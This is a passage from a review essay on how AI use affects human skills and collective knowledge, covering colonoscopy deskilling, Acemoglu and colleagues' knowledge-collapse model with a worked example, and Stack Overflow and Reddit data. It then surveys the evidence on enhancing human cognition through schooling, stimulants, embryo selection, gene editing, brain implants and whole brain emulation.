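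The Polish doctors' detection rate seems to have fallen even though they still did nearly half of their procedures without AI after the system arrived, so continued practice may not be enough to protect a skill. The most likely reason for the difference from Go is feedback. A Go player learns the next morning which moves lost the game, whereas a doctor who misses an adenoma usually never finds out. If feedback is the reason, practising without AI protects a skill only when people can find out how well they did.

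The convenience of AI makes all of this harder. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Liu and colleagues doubt that asking users to restrain themselves will do much, and want developers to build systems that sometimes withhold help, though a student can always switch to a chatbot that doesn't.

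### Effects over years and on expert researchers

Nobody knows what ten years of heavy AI use does to a person. Most of the experiments lasted from 15 minutes to a few lessons and tested people immediately afterwards. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of AI use, but a comparison within the span of university studies is weak evidence about the effects over a career.

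Companies have records of AI use by a great many people, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records show how people use the skills they have, not whether they are forming new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper explicitly does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale. It would also be hard to keep a comparison group from using AI during a long experiment. In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

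In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming practice site with no enforced limits on AI, from 2018 to 2025. Yao matched them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Someone who uses AI to practise more can submit work on the site that is just as good as the work of someone who uses it to avoid practising. Yao concludes that the patterns are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds admitting the first kind of user and keeping out the second. However, the programmers chose how to use AI, and the more dedicated ones would probably have outperformed the others even without it.

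There is even less evidence about expert researchers. They may gain more than students do, since they know enough to question an answer and to notice what is interesting about it. They may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In early 2025, the research organisation METR timed 16 experienced programmers working on their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then and may no longer slow programmers down, but that would not make people any better at judging how the tools affect their own work.

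The case of the Polish doctors suggests that long experience may not protect a skill, but spotting a growth on a screen is a narrow visual task. A mathematician's judgment of which problem is worth a year's work develops over decades, partly through failed attempts. If AI makes many of those attempts for her, she may see more ideas tested than any earlier mathematician could, or she may miss the experience that would have taught her which problems to choose. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, one of the colonoscopy researchers, as saying there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

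## Whether shared knowledge grows or shrinks when AI gives the answers

People who work something out for themselves often produce knowledge that others can use. A programmer who spends an afternoon tracking down a rare bug fixes her own software, and if she posts the solution online, thousands of strangers can use it. If an AI system finds the bug in a minute, she saves the afternoon but has nothing to post.

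In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar of MIT model what could happen if a whole society made that trade. Everyone gains at first, but people add less and less to general knowledge. In the worst case, the "knowledge collapse" of the title, people stop learning and general knowledge falls to nothing. The paper is purely theoretical, so it can explain how a collapse might happen but not how likely one is.

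### How AI advice can erode general knowledge

Acemoglu and his co-authors assume that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. An investor needs general knowledge, such as what a bond is, and knowledge of her own situation, such as how much she can afford to lose. Reading about finance gives her some of both and also adds a little to what the whole community knows. She gets almost no benefit from adding to the community's knowledge, so she ignores it when she decides how much to study. With AI advice on what suits her own situation, she has less reason to study, and the advice itself adds nothing to what the community knows.

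In symbols, let G(z) be the chance that an estimate of precision z is close enough to be useful. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so it rises as typical errors get smaller.) In the simplest version, a person gets

payoff = G(X) · G(Y) − cost of effort,

where X is the precision of general knowledge and Y is the precision of what she knows about her own situation. Because the two chances multiply, perfect advice about her own situation is worthless if general knowledge is gone. Y has three parts:

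Y = y₀ + b·e + a.

Here y₀ is what she knows to begin with, e is her effort, b is how much that effort teaches her, and a is the accuracy of the AI advice. She keeps studying until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her, which gives

e = [b · G(X) · g(Y)]^ε.

g(Y) is the gain in G(Y) from a little more precision, and it shrinks as Y rises. ε (epsilon) measures how strongly effort responds to its payoff. More general knowledge therefore makes people study harder, and more accurate AI makes them study less. Finally, general knowledge changes from one period to the next:

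1/X_next = 1/(X + N·e) + d.

N is the number of people who pool what they learn, and d is how fast knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and financial products appear.

Whether knowledge can collapse suddenly depends on whether ε is above 4. When X is close to zero, about d·X² of the knowledge goes out of date each period, so people need to put in effort proportional to X² to replace it. But G(X) is then proportional to the square root of X, so the effort they put in is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, this effort shrinks faster than X² as X falls, so a small stock of knowledge keeps shrinking. If ε is below 4, even a tiny stock grows back.

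### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up to illustrate the model. Let ε be 8, so a 10% fall in the payoff to effort cuts effort by 57%. Let d be 0.1 and y₀ be 1, and suppose one person's study barely changes her own Y. Without AI, everyone's combined learning adds 20·G(X)^8 to X each period.

| Chance of being right about one's own situation | Chance of being right about general matters, high-knowledge state | Tipping point for general knowledge | Decisions that succeed |
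|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| 73% | 96% | 54% | 70% |
| 74% | 91% | 67% | 67% |
| 76% | no such state | none | 0% |

In the high-knowledge state, new learning exactly replaces knowledge that goes out of date. If general knowledge falls below the tipping point, people study too little to restore it, and it gradually falls to zero. As AI gets more accurate, the level of general knowledge in the high-knowledge state falls and the tipping point rises. The two levels meet when AI advice raises people's accuracy about their own situations to about 75%. Beyond that, general knowledge falls to zero from any starting level.

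The last column rises and then falls, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this happens quite generally, given a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own situations. Once advice is good, improving it further helps little, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more because there is less of it left. With ε below 4, general knowledge declines steadily as AI improves rather than collapsing suddenly, but very accurate AI still leaves people worse off.

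### Limiting accuracy or pooling more knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator that makes AI advice less accurate by adding random errors. In the best policy they find, the regulator first suppresses the advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves, and then allows it back with a permanent cap on its accuracy.

Suppose general knowledge in the example has fallen to 50% while AI advice keeps people's accuracy about their own situations at 73%. General knowledge will keep falling because it is below the tipping point of 54%. Banning the advice lowers the tipping point to 35%, so knowledge recovers, and the regulator can allow the same advice again once knowledge passes 54%. If knowledge had already fallen below 35%, a ban would not reverse the decline. The paper judges policies by their long-run average, which gives no weight to the people who go without AI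 advice during the ban.

Kallel and El Louadi (*The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, 2026) doubt that any government could cap AI accuracy in practice. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country with the best models has little interest in a treaty that caps them. Accuracy has many dimensions, so a cap would be hard to define and harder to check across borders. They accept that individual professions could manage a milder version, since several already restrict how their members give advice. A cap would also be hard to defend to a patient who received a deliberately worse diagnosis for the sake of future medical knowledge.

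Better pooling of what people learn, through open repositories, professional networks and public forums, has none of these problems. In the model it always makes people better off, because each person's effort adds to more people's knowledge, which makes their own effort more worthwhile. Kallel and El Louadi think this is the more useful remedy, and any country can start on it alone. But the protection grows slowly. In the example, if ten times as many people pooled their learning, collapse would begin at 80% instead of 75%.

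AI systems can also pool people's knowledge, with less certain results. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that is trained on people's beliefs and gives them back a summary, which then influences its later training data. In the model, if the system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Several local systems, each trained on one topic or community, reliably help, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing. A few companies now supply most of the chatbots that people consult, which is closer to the single global system.

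### If AI adds to general knowledge

In the basic model, AI never discovers anything of general use. Kallel and El Louadi call this the assumption most vulnerable to contrary evidence, and cite AlphaFold's protein structures as a lasting addition to what biologists know. AI's mathematical results from the past year are further evidence against the assumption.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in an extension where AI generates data of its own, as programs do when they play games against themselves or search for proofs that a computer can check. These data add a fixed amount s to general knowledge each period:

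1/X_next = 1/(X + N·e + s) + d.

If AI also adds to general knowledge, that knowledge never reaches zero. In the example, people without AI add about 19 units to X each period in the high-knowledge state. If AI added one unit, general knowledge would stay at 90% or more even if nobody studied. With the most accurate AI in the table, 71% of decisions would then succeed, more than in any row of the table. The example is invented, but in it, assuming that AI adds to general knowledge changes the result from total collapse to a better outcome than before.

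The extension still implies that more accurate advice leaves people with less general knowledge, because it holds s fixed as accuracy rises. But a model that gives better advice may well be better at research too, and if s grew fast enough, general knowledge could rise along with accuracy. The kind of discovery also matters, because X stands for knowledge that helps people make sense of their own cases. A proof that no mathematician can follow may add very little to X.

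AI could also help people share what they learn, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. In the equations, this has the same effect as increasing N. In another extension, N grows in proportion to exp(η·a), where a is AI accuracy. General knowledge still vanishes as accuracy increases without limit, provided η is below ε/2. So this objection holds only if AI improves sharing faster than it discourages learning, and neither rate is known.

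### How strongly people respond, and who teaches

Nobody has measured ε. Even at the threshold of 4, a 10% fall in the payoff to effort cuts effort by about a third. That seems a lot for doctors or engineers, whose licences and reputations depend on what they know, though a hobbyist who wants a script to work has no such reason to keep studying. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, acknowledges that AI erodes knowledge without eliminating it where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training.

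None of the extensions gives a value for ε, and one makes the threshold uncertain too. In the basic model, halving people's effort also halves what they contribute to others. If it cut their contribution by only 29%, ε would have to exceed 8 for a sudden collapse to be possible. Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating the response by following firms or regions that adopt AI at different times and counting what people there share publicly. They warn that this would measure the response over a few years, whereas collapse depends on habits and institutions that take much longer to change.

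The model also has no old people. Everyone lives for one period, has the same motives, and produces general knowledge only as a by-product. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that human societies have always included people who work mainly to pass knowledge on. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argues that humans evolved long lives partly because women past childbearing age helped to provide for the young. A senior surgeon, for example, trains residents to pass on what she knows rather than to solve a case of her own, so AI advice gives her no reason to stop.

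Robbins points out that such teachers would have the same effect in the equations as AI-generated data, a steady inflow that keeps X above zero. The extension therefore shows what these teachers would achieve, though Acemoglu and colleagues did not design it for them. But today's senior surgeons spent decades learning without AI. If the residents they train learn less, there will be fewer experts to teach in thirty years, and the inflow will shrink. So older generations could delay a collapse for a long time without preventing it.

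Some versions of the problem have a simpler solution. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses models built on Rogers' paradox, a puzzle from the study of cultural evolution. Copying takes less effort than learning, but copiers depend on others to keep knowledge up to date, so a population that can copy may end up no better off than one that cannot. In one of these models, the paradox disappears if people learn for themselves after finding that an answer they copied from an AI system fails. They must first notice the failure, which is easy when a program crashes but much harder with a missed adenoma.

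### When AI filters what researchers see

AI could also affect new ideas without making anybody lazy. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (2026), Mi, Xie and colleagues model AI as a filter between existing knowledge and the people who turn it into inventions. The refined knowledge x that reaches researchers is the total stock divided by the level of AI, and each researcher's productivity is

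f(x) = F · exp(p·u − q·u²), where u = ln(x/x₀).

F and x₀ only set the scale. The p term represents the benefit of having more ideas to combine, and the q term represents the burden of having too much to take in. Productivity therefore peaks at u = p/(2q) and falls on either side.

When researchers have very little refined knowledge to work with, faster AI progress gives them more of it and makes them more productive. When they have far too much, faster progress relieves the overload. Just below the peak, however, the filter removes material that researchers could still have used. Mi and colleagues call this range the "AI trap". They give the example of grooves designed for space shuttle runways, which road engineers later used to keep cars from skidding. An AI tool built for road engineers might have discarded research on runways as irrelevant.

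The trap is less serious than its name suggests. Each researcher in it becomes less productive, but the economy still grows faster when AI progresses faster, because society moves more people into research. The model also assumes that only people have new ideas, which will be harder to defend if AI systems keep solving open problems. The warning about filters would still apply to any research people still do.

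### Questions that people no longer ask in public

Writers on knowledge collapse most often cite the example of Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by 25%, relative to similar websites, within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A later study comparing topics within the site estimated an average decline of 14%.

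The questions people still post are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI system classify 54,600 questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of easy questions was concentrated in topics the site already covered extensively, where AI has the most material to learn from.

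The loss to public knowledge is smaller than the decline in activity suggests, since another basic question about loops adds little. But a larger share of advanced questions doesn't mean there were more of them. If the total number of questions fell by more than 72%, the number of advanced questions fell too. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the decline is also concentrated among newer users, some of whom might have become the experts who answer questions later.

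A smaller site in the same network shows how hard it is to identify the cause. Developers who work with the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum asked 8,316 questions on their site in 2022 and 873 in 2025, a fall of almost 90%. But *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that questions had already fallen by 64% in the cryptocurrency slump of 2018 to 2020, and that another slump came just as AI assistants arrived. The number of experts on the site had also been falling for years.

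Reddit, which hosts thousands of discussion groups, has had no comparable decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 90 hobby groups with 26 groups that give practical advice on matters such as law, money and computer trouble. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice groups rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby groups, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Detection software found too little AI-written text to hide even the smallest decline that earlier studies of Reddit had reported.

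Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis on 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found false effects as large as the published ones. Groups that answer questions asked out of curiosity lost 18% of their posts after ChatGPT, but they had already been shrinking at that rate. These results are a good reason to distrust any single estimate of the decline on Stack Overflow. They are weaker evidence that AI has no effect there, because programmers adopted AI early and can test its answers immediately, while someone facing eviction may want to hear from a person who has been through it.

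The evidence is thinner for Wikipedia. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study, co-written by Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, as finding that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the same study as reporting "bounded effects" on contributions.

### More successful scientists and narrower science

Scientists have strong reasons to publish whether or not they use AI, so any harm to shared knowledge may take a different form. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. Scientists who used AI had consistently better careers, but science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. Work that used AI moved towards the areas richest in data and prompted less follow-on research. Hao and colleagues conclude that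 AI tools seem to automate established fields more than they open new ones.

On Stack Overflow, data-rich topics lost share and rare ones gained it. Both patterns could arise because AI works best where data are plentiful. A programmer who gets an AI answer to a common question has little reason to post anything, but a scientist who gets an AI result in a well-studied field has good reason to publish it.

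The papers do not show whether AI caused the better careers, because ambitious scientists may have adopted it first. They also span several eras of AI, and much of the AI in them analysed data rather than advising people, so they do not test the mechanism in Acemoglu's model. A field that studies fewer topics can still learn a great deal by concentrating on problems it can solve. The danger is that nobody studies topics with poor data, and a model trained on existing papers will not easily reveal what they left out.

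### Whether anyone could see a collapse coming

The field evidence bears on one step of the model, in which people contribute less in public once AI answers their questions, as has probably happened on Stack Overflow. Nobody has observed the next step, in which general knowledge declines and people study even less as a result. Kallel and El Louadi add that programmers may still be reasoning just as much in private chats and company documents, where researchers can't count it. If so, the public loses access to that knowledge, but the programmers are still learning.

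Kallel and El Louadi suggest watching whether AI advice gets worse as the public record shrinks. But in Acemoglu's equations, the advice stays equally accurate and loses its value because people no longer know enough to use it. General knowledge could therefore be shrinking even if chatbots kept giving accurate answers. To find out, researchers would have to test what people and professions know without AI, and repeat the tests for many years.

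Even if people stopped learning entirely, the loss of knowledge would take a long time to become noticeable. In the worked example, if everyone stopped studying at once and AI added nothing, the chance of being right about general matters would fall from 99% to 65% after ten periods and to 25% after a hundred. Each period is one cohort of learners, so the four years that ChatGPT has been available may be too short to reveal a decline.

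## How far and how soon human brains could be enhanced

The experiments on AI and learning measure how well people use the brains they have. Biologists, doctors and engineers are also trying to improve the brain itself. The methods available today add a few IQ points at best, and nobody has yet shown that any method that might add fifty would work in people.

IQ tests are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The tests measure reasoning on short problems with known answers, not curiosity or a sense of which problems are worth a year's work. Most of the evidence on enhancement still uses IQ or a similar measure.

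### Training, drugs and brain stimulation

Among ways to enhance cognition, schooling has the best evidence. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined data on more than 600,000 people in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018) and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. The high estimate comes from comparing children who just made the age cut-off for starting school with children who just missed it, and the low one comes from studies of adults that adjust for their earlier scores. These studies mostly concern ordinary schooling, so they don't establish that a scientist with twenty years of education would gain anything from another year.

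In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed 87 publications on computer games that exercise working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. People improved at the games and at similar tasks, but they did not reliably improve on intelligence tests in studies that also gave the comparison group something to do.

Stimulant drugs raise the levels of chemicals that keep the brain alert. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in healthy adults and found average gains of 0.21 standard deviations on methylphenidate (Ritalin) and 0.12 on modafinil. These would equal about three and two IQ points, though the trials tested memory and attention rather than IQ. The gains last only while the drug is active.

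The drugs may help even less with hard problems. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people puzzles that involved choosing the most valuable set of items that would fit in a bag with a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer and tried more combinations, but each attempt achieved less, and they were no more likely to find the best answer. Those who did better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate. This small study is a reason to doubt that stimulants make scientists more inventive, because research is more like choosing among many combinations than like pressing a button quickly.

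Electrical stimulation sends a weak current through the scalp to alter how readily brain cells fire. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) gave it to adults aged 65 to 88 for twenty minutes on four consecutive days, and their recall of word lists was still better a month later. In 2025 George Zacharopoulos and colleagues tried a different form of stimulation on 72 younger adults learning a method of calculation. It helped people with weaker connections between the frontal and parietal brain regions. If that pattern holds generally, the most able researchers may have the least to gain. Neither study found a rise in general intelligence.

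### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection adds one step to in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the effects of thousands of genetic variants that are more common in people with higher test scores. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over choosing at random is about

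gain = i(n) · r · 15/√2 IQ points.

Here i(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of n random draws from a normal distribution tends to be. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The term r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The √2 is there because only half of the variance in the score lies within families, so the standard deviation among embryos from the same couple is smaller than among strangers by a factor of √2.

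If the score explains 10% of the variance in IQ, then r² is 0.10 and r is about 0.32. Ten viable embryos would give

1.54 × 0.32 × 10.6 ≈ 5 points.

An early and influential estimate, from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), was more than twice as high, at 11.5 points gained from ten embryos. They assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among the embryos. Under the formula, that requires a score that explains half of all variation in IQ, and no such score exists. Despite their high estimate, they expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

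Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used an existing polygenic score that explained 4.3% of the variance in cognitive test results among 919 young Greek men. They combined the men's genomes to simulate embryos from 500 imaginary couples. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing from five, a more typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

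Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten would only about double the gain. Karavani and colleagues estimated 1.7 times the gain, but their simplified formula slightly understates the increase, and the exact values of i(n) give 2.1 times. Improving the score helps more, because a score that explains four times as much variance doubles the gain.

### Scores that work less well between siblings

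A polygenic score can predict IQ partly because it reflects the kind of family a person grew up in. Suppose parents with a certain variant tend to have more education, and their children do better at school because of the books and help at home. The variant will then predict test scores even if it has no effect on the children's brains. This part of the prediction doesn't help a couple choose among their own embryos, since all of them would grow up in the same home.

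Researchers can remove this effect by comparing siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) did so with British non-identical twins, including roughly a thousand pairs who had taken cognitive tests. The correlation between the score and general ability was 0.30 among unrelated young adults but 0.15 between twins. That halves the expected gain from selecting among ten embryos, from about 5 IQ points to about 2.5, though the uncertainty in the twin estimate means the gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 4 points.

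The gain from any such score also has a ceiling. The critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* starts from an estimate that common variants explain 14% of the variation in IQ within families. With a perfect score, the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 points. The essay notes that a person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average when they retake the test a month later. An older analysis, *Embryo selection*, put the ceiling at 9 points, but it assumed that common variants explain a third of the variation and did not reduce that figure to reflect variation within families.

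Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection, claims a much better polygenic score. RiotIQ's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* publicises a study of 4,642 pairs of British siblings, in which the score's correlation with cognitive test results fell only slightly within families, from 0.41 to 0.36. The participants had taken a 13-question test lasting a few minutes, and people who took it twice often got rather different results. When the company's researchers corrected for this unreliability, the correlation within families rose to 0.46.

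The correction is reasonable in principle, because genes affect a person's ability but not her luck on the day. But the company kept its method secret, so outsiders can't check the score's accuracy. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the study for that reason. The score was also weaker outside the population used to build it, keeping about two-thirds of its strength among African American children and somewhat less among East Asian American children.

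The table shows the formula's result for each figure. The last column gives how many standard deviations the score itself would have to rise to add 105 IQ points, or seven standard deviations of IQ, which is Benson-Tilsen's target.

| Basis for the estimate | r | Gain from best of 10 embryos | Rise in score needed for 105 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, between twins | 0.15 | 2.4 points | 47 SD |
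| Score explaining 10% of variance | 0.32 | 5.2 points | 22 SD |
| Herasight's claim, uncorrected | 0.36 | 5.8 points | 20 SD |
| Herasight's claim, corrected | 0.46 | 7.4 points | 15 SD |
| Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 0.71 | 11.5 points | 10 SD |

All of these gains assume that the chosen embryo leads to a birth, but many embryos do not. Suppose a couple has five embryos, each with a 50% chance of success, and transfers them one at a time, from best to worst, until one succeeds. The expected gain then falls by more than 40%, from 3.9 points to 2.2 for a score that explains 10% of the variance.

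The result for a single child is also very uncertain. In one of Karavani and colleagues' examples, selecting an embryo using a more predictive polygenic score than today's raises the child's expected IQ from 100 to 106, but her actual IQ could easily be anywhere from 88 to 125. She would still have about a one-in-four chance of a below-average IQ.

Parents can already buy polygenic embryo screening, although fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care. Professional societies have warned that it is not ready, according to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026). Every estimate of the cognitive gain comes from simulations or from people whose parents never selected them. In related work on disease, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (2026)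 found that breast cancer scores usually differed only modestly between a couple's embryos.

### What five points would do at the top

A small rise in average IQ would greatly increase the number of people with exceptionally high scores. On a normal curve, about 0.14% of people score above 145. If everyone gained 5 points, 0.38% would, almost three times as many. The number above 160 would rise nearly fourfold.

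Embryo selection can reach only babies conceived by IVF, who were about 2.6% of American births in 2023, or roughly 95,000. If every one of those couples had ten viable embryos and selection raised their child's IQ by 5 points, about 360 of the babies, rather than 130, would eventually score above 145. That would raise the number of such people born nationwide that year by about 5%, which is worth something but would hardly change the supply of exceptional researchers.

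An average gain of 5 IQ points would not produce the people Benson-Tilsen wants. It would make an IQ of 205 about ten times as common, but the expected number of people with that IQ in a population of eight billion would still be only about 0.1.

### Repeated selection and large-scale editing

One round of selection is limited to the combinations that two parents happen to produce. To go further, scientists would have to select repeatedly or write the variants they want into the DNA.

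In repeated selection, scientists would read the DNA of a group of embryos, choose the best ones, grow eggs and sperm from their stem cells, combine these to make new embryos, and start again. *Iterated embryo selection* explains that this would fit several generations of selection into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. Picking the best of ten in each round raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations. With a score that explains 10% of the variance, reaching Benson-Tilsen's target would take about twenty rounds, or ten years if each took six months. With the correlation Lin and colleagues found between twins, it would take more than forty rounds. The real numbers would be higher, since each round leaves less variation for the next.

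The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Biologists can do this in mice, but inefficiently. In 2023 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan made eggs from the cells of male mice, and 630 of the resulting embryos produced seven pups. In 2025 a group at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and induced them to discard half of their chromosomes. After fertilisation, about 9% of the 82 eggs developed into six-day-old embryos, all of which had abnormal chromosomes. The researchers expected to need at least another decade before trying the method in patients.

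Editing would avoid the rounds of selection but require many changes. According to *Embryo editing*, the largest effect one 2015 study found for a single variant was about half an IQ point. Gaining 105 points would take more than 200 edits if each added that much, and about a thousand if each added a tenth of a point. Editing also requires knowing which variants themselves affect IQ. Selection can use a score based on variants that lie close to those, because parents usually pass on the two together, but editing a neighboring variant would achieve nothing.

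Gene editing in large animals is still far short of the hundreds of different changes this would take. The company eGenesis has bred pigs with 69 edits so that surgeons can transplant their kidneys into people, but 59 of those edits disable copies of the same viral sequence, which is much easier than editing hundreds of different sequences. Even one cut can harm a human embryo. Michael Zuccaro and colleagues found in 2020 that embryos often lost part or all of a chromosome when an editing enzyme cut it. Newer editors that change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands are safer, but nobody has shown that they can make hundreds of changes in an embryo that then develops normally.

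Scientists could instead edit cells in a dish, check them and make an embryo from one that passes. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main difficulty would then be restoring the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes a cell uses. An embryo needs the right marks to develop, and nobody fully knows how to restore them in a human cell.

In a 2025 article in *Nature*, Peter Visscher and colleagues predicted that editing many variants in human embryos could become feasible within three decades. They were writing about disease, where a few well-chosen edits might have a large effect. If they are right, the first adults with many edits would appear in the second half of this century. Benson-Tilsen is much more optimistic, guessing that a strong genetic method would take five to ten years given enough money, but several of the steps involved have never worked in any primate.

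Even if every step worked, the gains might be smaller than calculated, because the formulas assume that each variant adds the same amount however many others a person has. That assumption fits people within the normal range, but nobody who has ever lived has had a genome that would score twenty standard deviations above average. Breeding made meat chickens grow more than four times as fast in 2005 as in 1957, but many also suffered from leg and heart problems. Breeders could weigh the birds in every generation and adjust their selection, whereas with repeated embryo selection, nobody would know how the early rounds had turned out until a child grew up.

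The gain Benson-Tilsen himself calculates is also less than half of the 105 IQ points he is aiming for. He calculates that raising a score by ten standard deviations would add about 50 points, which would still be extraordinary, since the average child would score 150.

Benson-Tilsen's optimistic ceiling for editing adult brains is a gain of two or three standard deviations, because many of the relevant genes act before birth or in childhood. The gene editor would also have to reach billions of brain cells. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor made for his specific mutation, but it corrected only one letter of DNA, in the liver, which drugs reach far more easily than the brain.

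### What brain implants do now

Brain-computer interfaces record the activity of brain cells and turn it into commands. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on threads finer than a hair, which a robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement. By September 2025 the company had implanted it in 12 people, most of whom were paralysed. The first, Noland Arbaugh, could move a cursor by thinking about it. In a test of clicking on targets, he reached about 8 bits per second, slightly slower than a healthy person with a mouse.

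Implants can also restore speech. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford worked with a woman who could no longer talk clearly, and decoded her attempted speech at 62 words per minute. Normal conversation runs at about 160. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis gave a man with motor neurone disease a system that got 97.5% of his words right.

A speech implant greatly helps someone who cannot speak, but a healthy researcher would gain nothing from it because she can already talk faster than it can decode. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. If so, a faster connection to a computer would not speed up the researcher's thinking. She can already look things up on a phone, and with an implant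 she would still have to decide what to ask and make sense of the answer.

Restoring speech is easier than raising intelligence. The patient still knows what she wants to say, and the implant only has to read it. To improve her reasoning, an implant would have to change the activity of brain cells that already work, and no one knows what the better activity would look like. Neuralink's device also has only about one electrode for every 16 million neurons in the human cortex.

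The strongest evidence that an implant could improve thinking comes from memory. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded cells in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, in eight people who had electrodes there because of epilepsy. They worked out which patterns of activity preceded successful recall in each patient, then stimulated the brain with those patterns. Patients did about 35% better on a picture-memory task than they had without stimulation. Epilepsy often damages memory, so some of this gain may have been repair rather than enhancement. Still, the study suggests that an implant might reproduce the patterns a brain makes when it performs best, even if nobody understands them, though it would be limited to what that brain can already do.

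Brain implants for paralysis and speech loss could become ordinary medical products within several years. No comparable forecast exists for an implant that makes a healthy person more intelligent, because no laboratory has shown a design that would do this.

### How close anyone is to emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation would need a map of a person's brain, a way to infer from the map how every cell behaves, and a computer to run the result. Mapping has advanced quickly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed.

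A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing 523 million connections, after about nine years of work by more than 150 researchers. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times larger, and a human brain more than a million times larger. If the volume researchers can map doubled every two years, they would be able to map a whole mouse brain after about 18 years and a human brain after about 40. AI could speed this up a good deal, since much of the cost comes from people correcting the errors software makes when tracing cells.

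Computers are less of an obstacle. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain with very simple model neurons would take about 10^18 operations per second, which the largest supercomputers now reach. Electrically realistic neurons would require about 10,000 times as many. In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese colleagues simulated a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, at up to 32 times slower than real time. They based its wiring on average patterns rather than a map of any real mouse's brain, so the simulation tested the software and the machine without copying a mind.

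The hardest step is probably reproducing a brain's behaviour from a map of its wiring. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but they still cannot reproduce everything the worm does. A map of dead tissue shows where cells connect but gives little information about how strongly they connect, how the connections change with experience, or what the chemicals between cells are doing.

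### Whether higher ability leads to more discovery

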